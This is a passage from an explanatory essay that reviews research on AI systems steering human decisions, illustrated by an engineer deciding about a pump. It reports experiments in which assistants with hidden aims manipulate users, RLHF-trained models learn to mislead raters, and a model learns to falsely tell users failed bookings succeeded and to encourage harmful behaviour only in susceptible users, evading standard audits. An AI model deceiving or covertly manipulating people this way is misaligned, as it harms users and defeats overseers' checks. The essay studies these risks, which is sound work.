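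In the first experiment, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face whenever their choice earned a reward. The adversary could decide when to assign rewards but had to assign exactly 25 to each square, so an auditor who checked only the totals would have found no difference between them. People chose the adversary's target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary tended to place rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen.

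Simulations also suggest that the adversary exploited something specific to people. It got the network trained on human choices to pick the target square 76.4 percent of the time, but a standard learning algorithm only 55.2 percent of the time. An adversary trained to exploit that algorithm showed the reverse pattern, reaching 73.4 percent against the algorithm and 58.1 percent against the network.

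The second experiment tested attention. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about the person's responses. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The researchers call this increase modest but point out how little the adversary could control.

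The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible and played against 209 people. It made large repayments at first to encourage investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid random amounts. As in Li and Yin's experiments, the same method was also used for the opposite goal. A version that played against 155 people was designed to equalize earnings, and it left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either the first version or the random trustee.

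The researchers didn't need to name a bias to do any of this. They describe the weaknesses the adversary exploited as generalisations of traditional cognitive biases, and leave the exact relationship to future research. A program of this kind could therefore exploit a predictable error that psychologists haven't identified, and a reviewer who checked only for known biases would miss it.

Each reward in these games was worth one cent, so people had little reason to be on their guard. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but described its possible implications as "quite staggering".

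Some people are also easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the choice task and the attention task with smaller networks that are easier to interpret. They report that people's behaviour before any steering predicted how susceptible they were (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36 percent of people resisted. Those who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. If the same holds at work, someone could use an ordinary decision log to identify the operators who are easiest to steer before trying to steer them, although the researchers propose using such logs to detect steering.

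Working in a team doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 75 students in 25 teams of three answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly trying to lower their scores. The assistant significantly harmed the performance of the 13 teams on which it used a data-driven model of how people assign trust (p < 0.01). For the other 12 teams, it used a model based on psychological theory, and the harm was not significant (p = 0.12), although the paper's abstract describes both models as effective. In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the psychological model mostly predicted decisions better than the general-purpose models did, so neither type is always better.

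### Whether people notice

After their last case, Li and Yin's participants rated the explanations on five-point scales for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities, and rated their trust in the AI. The ratings of altered explanations did not differ significantly from those of SHAP and LIME explanations, whichever target the software pursued. Li and Yin conclude that people generally do not notice anything abnormal in the altered explanations.

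The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers didn't ask participants to look for tampering. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had no faithful version to compare it with. Someone might find a score odd, assume there was a reason for it and still rate the explanation four out of five for usefulness.

The study could also have missed a small drop in the ratings. In the census task, 82 people rated the harmful explanations and 86 rated the SHAP explanations. If ratings vary by about one point between people, a comparison of these groups would miss a true drop of 0.3 points about half the time. Li and Yin also adjusted the ratings for participants' trust in AI, which they measured only after participants had seen the explanations. If the altered scores lowered that trust, the adjustment would hide part of their effect on the other ratings.

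A direct test would be to show people a mix of faithful and altered explanations and ask them to flag the altered ones. If they flagged 30 percent of each kind, they would be guessing. If they flagged 30 percent of the altered explanations and 5 percent of the faithful ones, they could sometimes tell the difference, even though they missed most of the altered ones.

The engineer would have more evidence than these participants because she sees the same pumps for months. She may notice that on Monday the screen lists normal pressure as a reason to stop, and on Thursday as a reason to keep running. But this wouldn't prove tampering, because the Shapley value of a reading can depend on the other readings. The participants' ratings show that people can find an invented explanation about as transparent as a real one, so a plant can't find out whether its explanations are faithful by asking its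 engineers how transparent they seem.

Feedback on outcomes makes problems easier to notice. The trivia teams learned the correct answer after every question, and those with the more damaging assistant gave its answers less and less weight. Musaffar and colleagues argue that this distrust came too late to prevent much of the harm. The teams were also reacting to wrong answers, which can have innocent causes. The engineer gets less feedback than the teams did, especially about the pumps she stops.

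### What protected people from deceptive explanations

Written explanations give people an argument to examine as well as a set of scores. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. For 300 of them, the verdict came with an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a false headline is true or that a true one is false, which is different from being unfaithful.

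Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations added another 0.32. For true headlines, deceptive explanations lowered belief by an estimated 0.72 points more than wrong verdicts alone did. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Traits that might be expected to protect people did not clearly do so. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a bare verdict, but low trust did not significantly reduce the extra effect of an explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence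 as one reason, but they did not measure knowledge objectively.

The logic of the explanation did matter for false headlines. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. People rated a false headline 0.35 points lower when its deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues infer that teaching people to spot bad arguments could help, but they did not test this.

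The experiment used only 28 headlines, and the researchers kept the explanations that ranked highest for relevance and lack of repetition, so the results may not apply to everything a language model writes. The explanations were also fixed texts, whereas a conversational assistant can answer objections. Such material is also difficult to check. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a 2024 preprint, includes an example from a parallel trivia experiment that treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for the headlines don't depend on this item.

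Checking for validity would help the engineer less than it helped these readers. A score of +30 for vibration contains no argument to check. A sentence such as "vibration has risen for nine days" supports stopping the pump but doesn't prove that the bearing will fail within the week, so the argument is logically invalid even when the sentence is true and faithful. If she rejected every explanation that fell short of proof, she would reject nearly all the honest ones too.

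## Conversational assistants and training on approval

When the explanation is a conversation, the engineer can object to it. Suppose an assistant recommends stopping the pump because of the vibration, and she types that the new coupling could explain it. A conversational assistant can reply that the vibration began to rise two days before the coupling was installed, whereas a fixed screen would keep showing the same trend.

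Nobody had to prepare that reply in advance, because a language model can write new candidates at every turn, whereas software that chooses a screen picks from a list. The engineer also gives her reasons when she objects, and the pump log doesn't record those. An assistant that aims to help her can use her reasons to address the fact that worries her, but one whose objective is agreement can use them to find which worry to argue away.

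### What makes a conversation persuasive

Some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

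In some conditions, the software also used a reward model to choose each reply. The researchers trained this model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At every turn, the software generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. The reward model is a response model with belief change as its objective, and the software uses it to pick replies in the same way as the pump system picks screens.

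| Change to the assistant | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Replies chosen by the reward model, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Replies chosen by the reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimated from the trend) | 1.6 |
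| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to give evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

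The advantage of AI over human persuaders seems to have a similar source. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children.

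The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), so speed and volume account for its lead.

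An engineer at work might respond differently from the people in these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes and were about opinions. She may have only a minute or two, and she can check some of the assistant's claims against the readings.

### Fitting the message to the person

The 0.4-point gain from personal information in the table combines three methods. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues added the person's initial rating and reasons to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on conversations paired with personal details such as age, gender and party. In the third, they gave those details to the reward model so that it could predict how that person would respond. The average gain was 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The third method comes closest to a response model fitted to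 an individual, although it used a profile rather than a record of the person's earlier decisions.

A smaller experiment found what looks like a much larger effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again.

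The researchers switched two kinds of personalisation on and off independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's personality. Context-based personalisation fitted the arguments to the participant's age, job, income, household and values, and every reply had to mention at least one of these facts. The evidence about the companies stayed the same, as did the order of the arguments.

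With context-based personalisation, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. Context-based personalisation also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). With style-based personalisation, 53.3 percent changed their ranking, compared with 40.8 percent without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants noticed the tailored arguments and felt more influenced by them, but did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

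The researchers had assigned the six possible rankings in rotation, so the personal facts were not the reasons for the AI's recommendation. The AI could have used someone's approaching retirement to argue for any ranking. Mentioning retirement to strengthen an argument is reframing, but claiming to recommend a company because the person will soon retire is fabrication.

The two sets of results are closer than they seem. Rahman and colleagues also asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, which is their measure most like the one in the political experiments. Personalisation made no visible difference to these ratings. The gap between the AI's first and last choices moved 27.6 points in the AI's favour with context-based personalisation and 27.4 points without it. But with so few participants, the margin of error is about 10 points either way,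 so the experiment could not have detected a gain as small as 0.43.

Oddly, the rankings changed but the ratings didn't. A slight push may be enough to reverse the order of two options that are nearly tied. If so, personalisation could matter at the pump mainly on days when the engineer is close to undecided. Alternatively, the study of 240 people may have overstated the effect on rankings, and a larger study would be needed to check.

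The studies also defined personalisation differently. In the stock experiment, even the assistant without personalisation received each participant's first ranking and reasons, the kind of information that the political experiments counted as personal. The 24-point difference therefore comes from adding a profile to an assistant that could already respond to what the person thought. The profile may also have been more relevant than in the political experiments, because age and income bear directly on how to invest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the type of decision and the contents of the profile could explain why findings on personalisation vary.

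In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, an AI given participants' sociodemographic profiles changed their opinions in short online debates more often than human debaters did. This comparison combines the effect of the profile with the AI's general skill, which the 2026 experiments show can be large. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same AI with and without the profile, as in the stock experiment.

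### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the stock experiment, participants could see the AI's ranking next to their own. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that concealed what they were arguing for. Each of the 233 participants considered either three purchases or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

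Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The three assistants all ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions. The neutral one was told to serve the user's interests. The second had one of the harmful options as a secret target and would score 100 points if the user chose it, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. The third had the same instructions as the second, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

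| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two purchase figures as 35.8 and 62.3 percent. That would reduce the difference from 33 to about 27 points, which is still large.

The list of tactics made no significant difference to how many people switched, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm. But the two manipulative assistants also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, so the aim was not the only difference between them and the third assistant. All three assistants received the participant's personality traits, so the experiment can't show whether knowing those traits made the manipulation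 more effective.

Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful, but some became suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2 percent of those with the second assistant and 28.9 percent of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about it. None of those with the neutral assistant did. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. Participants were playing customers and had none of their own money at stake, which may have made them easier to influence.

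### Steering that nobody designed

Sabour and colleagues wrote the harmful aim into the instructions. Similar behaviour can also emerge from ordinary training, because many developers train language models on human approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

1. A language model writes answers, and people rate them.
2. A reward model learns to predict the ratings.
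3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

Raters predictably overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that sound confident, run long or agree with their own views. The reward model learns these tendencies along with real signs of quality, since both help to predict the ratings. Answers that exploit the tendencies then score higher, so training makes them more common without anyone having to specify the biases.

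Suppose the engineers at the plant rate an assistant's explanations with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Half of its recommendations are right. The engineers approve 90 percent of the explanations for right recommendations and 40 percent of those for wrong ones, so overall approval is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 percent. If more confident wording raises approval of the explanations for wrong recommendations to 60 percent, overall approval rises to 75 percent. Without the new wording, the assistant would have to be right 70 percent of the time to gain the same ten points, which may be much harder than changing the wording.

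Training on correct decisions instead of approval, as in HD-RL, removes this particular incentive where the right answers are known.

One form of the problem is sycophancy, in which a model confirms what the user already believes. If the engineer blames the coupling, a sycophantic assistant agrees that it is the likely cause, which reinforces her confirmation bias. Researchers have found sycophancy in many language models, but it is unclear how much comes from the initial training text and how much from later training on feedback.

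### More convincing without being more correct

If training exploits raters' mistakes, approval should rise faster than correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the text in front of them. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

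The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because people checking programs tend to write simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
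|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented statistics that people found authoritative. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

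Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the question-answering results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the texts so short that, in 86 to 88 percent of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the text at all. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so training could reward little except sounding plausible.

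Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting with general preferences and switched to a newer language model that could read the whole text. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the whole text. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

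*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics' post on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, Wen and colleagues. They argue that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that withholding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these conditions and presented its set-up as ordinary practice.

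The dispute clarifies when the problem arises. Training on approval improved accuracy once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. At the plant, the engineer often can't check whether a recommendation was right, so training an assistant on her ratings would be more like the original experiment than the repaired one.

### Learning whom to target

Chandna and colleagues say that training on approval has already led commercial systems to mislead people, and they attribute this to feedback from users rather than from paid raters. A paid rater usually judges answers without telling the model anything about themselves, so training can only find tricks that work on raters in general. A user who clicks a thumbs up has also written the messages that came before it, so training can connect what those messages reveal about the person to the kind of answer that gets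 approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports an experiment on this difference. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The users disliked hearing about errors, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

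In another setting, users described problems such as drug use and said they wanted to continue. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the assistant for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user's description gave clues to their character, such as whether they were easily convinced or made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others sound advice. The result held when the descriptions did not say that gameable users were gullible.

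Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Checking a sample of conversations could also miss it. If 2 percent of conversations are with susceptible users, and all of those contain harmful advice, an auditor who reads 100 conversations at random has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of seeing none of them.

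Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in standard safety training data had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this led the assistant to stop claiming false bookings and instead discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to recognise as harmful, since a good travel agent might ask the same thing.

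The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit susceptible users if their messages reveal their susceptibility. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers set their proportion in the simulation. Real people might also punish bad advice when they discover the missing ticket, but the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, so their ratings couldn't reflect what happened afterwards.

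### Whether the software models a bias

None of these experiments estimated a person's biases from a record of past decisions. The assistant in the simulation did respond differently to different people, but it may have learned only that encouragement wins approval when a user's description contains certain clues. It could follow that rule without representing why those users give way. Its written reasoning doesn't show whether it represented this, because that reasoning may not reflect how it chose its responses, and in it the assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good.

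The small gains from personalisation in the political experiments do not rule out larger gains from modelling a person's biases. Those experiments used profiles of people's opinions and circumstances, while a plant might have hundreds of records of how one engineer responded to explanations. To measure what such records add, researchers would have to give the same assistant the same evidence, with and without the engineer's records, and compare her decisions.

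An employer that never bought or built a response model could also end up with an assistant that steers its engineers. Without that model, a reviewer would have no estimate of how much the assistant sways each person, and would have to ask it about the same pump several times, posing as a different engineer each time, and compare the replies.

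## When choosing an explanation becomes manipulation

Unlike the neutral term "steering", "manipulation" usually implies criticism. Philosophers disagree about which influences deserve the term. Most place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. A designer needs to answer both, because manipulation may sometimes be justified. For example, few people would blame an interrogator for manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

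### Four accounts

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition fits software that puts temperature first on the engineer's screen because the log shows that she acts on it, as long as nobody has told her how the software chooses. It also explains why someone who finds out later may feel like a puppet.

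Some manipulation is done openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) discusses an example by the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. The employee drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. She relapses and loses the promotion.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that this is manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Neither word fits Gorin's example well, since nobody forced the colleague to drink or gave her a good reason to.

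Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on what the target notices. Suppose two engineers see the same screens, and one works out how the software chooses what to show. On this account, only the other engineer is manipulated, although the designer treated both alike. Klenk worries that policymakers who accept the account will teach people to spot manipulation instead of stopping those who do it.

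Klenk quotes a definition from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make people buy a drink without thinking about it. At the plant, showing the figures with a red border and a countdown would be more manipulative than showing them in plain text, even if the engineer knew why the border and countdown were there.

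Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can work through disgust without adding any information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. A gas alarm that makes everyone run before they think seems even less manipulative. Klenk adds that Sunstein's definition relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence, which would have to specify how much reflection is sufficient.

In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) calls Robert Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify manipulation. Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of these ideals. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is a model case because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

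Noggle's account of manipulation includes attention, which falls short of the ideal if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. A designer can therefore manipulate the engineer through a screen with no false statements, by making her think about the overdue service when the temperature matters more. Noggle judges the attempt by the influencer's own standards, so a designer who sincerely believes that service dates matter most isn't manipulating anyone by emphasising them. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which a sincere designer can still be manipulative.

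This account has trouble explaining nagging. If an assistant repeated "stop the pump" every 30 seconds until the engineer gave in, she might have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader theory in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's better judgement. It is not yet clear that all manipulative pressure works that way.

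In Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. He first called this carelessness. He explains in Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*| 

that the word wrongly suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care, and he now speaks of indifference.

This account covers both the employee who offers the drinks and a designer who has excellent reasons for wanting the engineer to stop the pump but shows her whatever explanation works best. Software that steers closely fits it too, because it scores explanations only by the decisions they are predicted to produce and the values of those decisions. Whether an explanation gives the engineer a reason doesn't affect its score unless the designer adds a term for that.

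Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. A job applicant who wears a suit to make a good impression may not care whether the suit shows how well they would do the job, yet wearing it seems innocent. Klenk could accept this, since he thinks manipulation is sometimes permissible and suspects it often is, as when parents influence young children. But the plant would then need a further argument to decide whether a manipulative screen is acceptable.

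### Three cases

The table applies the four accounts to three ways of steering the engineer.

| Is it manipulation? | True explanations, hidden target | False explanations that improve decisions | Frame that offsets a known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Yes, if the selection exploits a weakness | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Disputable if hidden, no if disclosed |
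| Sunstein: too little reflection | Unclear | Unclear | To some extent |
| Noggle: faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes, if the designer expects to mislead her | Yes | No |
| Klenk: indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the designer chose it |

In the first case, every statement on the screen is true, but the software selects them to serve a target the engineer can't see, as X-Selector did with its participants. For example, if the plant manager wants as few stops as possible, the screen leads with the normal pressure and the new coupling but leaves out the temperature.

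In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how much freedom providers have in choosing an explanation. They compared the counterfactual explanations that different algorithms produced for one rejected loan application. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. According to one algorithm, the applicant needed a bank account, and according to another, more money in other investments. To get a convenient explanation that is still technically correct, a provider can switch algorithms, change their settings, or repeatedly rerun one that involves chance.

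Sunstein's definition doesn't clearly settle this case, because the engineer reads true statements and thinks about them. She may reason well from facts that someone else picked to lead her to one conclusion. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on what the designer expects. If he leaves out the temperature to make her think nothing points to a fault, he is trying to give her a false belief. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of someone mentioning real plane crashes to keep another person from boarding a flight.

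Choosing among explanations is not always a threat. Goethals and colleagues use a distinction between cooperative settings, where both sides have the same goal, and adversarial ones, where their interests may conflict. Data scientists debugging their own company's model can benefit from several explanations. But a bank that discriminates can choose to tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan, without mentioning that belonging to another demographic group would have too. The plant falls between the two, since the engineer and her employer both want to prevent breakdowns but may disagree about how many stops are worth it.

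The second case includes Li and Yin's helpful explanations, whose invented scores made people more accurate in three of four tasks. It also includes exaggerated confidence. Suppose the engineer estimates a 30 percent risk, the system estimates 62, and she gives the system a weight of 0.6. She ends at about 49 percent. If the screen shows 82 instead, she ends at

30 + 0.6 × (82 − 30) = 61 percent.

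If 62 percent is the best available estimate, the false figure gives her a nearly correct belief about the pump but a false belief about the system. On Noggle's account, the designer manipulates her by trying to create that false belief about the system. The philosopher Anne Barnhill also requires that the fault be of a kind that typically goes against the person's interests, or probably does in this situation. With that condition, the display might not count as manipulation.

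A test of accuracy may not detect the harm caused by the false belief. If the screen wrongly lists discharge pressure as the main reason for stopping and the pressure sensor then breaks, an engineer who believes the screen may start ignoring good recommendations.

In the third case, the designer changes only the wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. A surgeon could give the survival rate to a patient who is too frightened of surgery. At the plant, the screen could show "62 percent chance of failing" to an engineer who tends to leave running pumps alone.

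On Noggle's account, this isn't manipulation, because the designer is trying to bring her judgement closer to the ideal. On an objective version of the account, it matters whether the designer has judged her bias correctly. Susser and colleagues' definition, which refers to exploiting weaknesses, is harder to apply because the designer means to correct one weakness with a frame that works only because of another, her susceptibility to wording.

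For Klenk, the same words could be manipulative at one plant and not at another. The screen is manipulative if the designer chose "failing" only because it produced more stops in a trial, but not if he chose it because it makes the reason for stopping easier to see. The screen could avoid most of the problem by stating that 62 of 100 such pumps fail within the week and 38 keep running, although it would still have to put one number first.

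Some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles typical examples of manipulation, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted a complaint and ask whether it is a problem. An engineer who complains about a screen may object to its secrecy, a false statement or an omission, and each calls for a different remedy.

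### Four axes for AI systems

Noggle's and Klenk's accounts of manipulation refer to what an influencer is trying to do. Williams and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant trained on approval can learn to exploit people even though nobody wanted it to. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of such unwitting manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe manipulation by AI systems along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

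A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Analysts can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. The incentive exists if a path leads from the system's output through a person's behaviour to the reward. In the pump example, the path runs from the explanation through the engineer's decision to the score, whether the score counts agreement or correct decisions. A program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn also has this incentive, and would be useless without it. The incentive alone is therefore not enough to show manipulation, and a system may never learn to act on it.

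Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that the system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect an objective. A tester can look for intent by changing how the system's actions affect the world and seeing whether it adapts. For example, the tester could simulate an engineer who no longer responds to temperature but still acts on vibration. If the software then learns to show vibration first, its earlier choice of temperature was probably not an accident. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would also count behaviour that a system tried once at random.

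Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The engineer might know that the screen adapts to her without knowing its objective, and it is unclear how much she has to know before the influence stops being covert. Asking her whether the system tried to change her mind is also unreliable, because she may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt her to say yes.

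Whether an explanation harms someone depends on what they would have been shown instead. In the earlier example where stopping was right 40 percent of the time, explanation B led to more correct decisions than A but fewer than C, so showing B helps the engineer if the alternative was A and harms her if it was C. Someone also has to decide what counts as a loss, such as a wrong decision or an hour of lost production.

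On these axes, selecting true facts to serve a hidden target and inventing false ones both involve an incentive and covertness. If the software plans its choices, they also involve intent. The false explanations improve decisions, so they look less harmful unless the reviewer counts the false belief itself as a harm. A frame that offsets a bias involves the same incentive, but its designer can make it much less covert by telling the engineer about it.

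A designer can also remove the incentive to mislead the person being advised by having the software choose explanations only for how faithfully they report the calculation, without predicting her response. But then the software couldn't learn which true explanation she finds easiest to understand.

### The case for helpful nudges

Thaler and Sunstein call their defence of helpful nudges libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people keep all their options, and paternalist because the designer tries to improve their choices. For example, making registration the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase the number of donors while still letting anyone refuse.

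Some defenders of nudges argue that influence is often unavoidable. A doctor has to give the survival rate, the fatality rate, or both in some order. A cafeteria manager has to place some food at eye level. The pump screen has to start with something, and if any order will influence the engineer, the designer might as well choose a helpful one. Showing everything wouldn't solve the problem. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) cites research in which people generally found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy.

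Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door and make him late for an interview.

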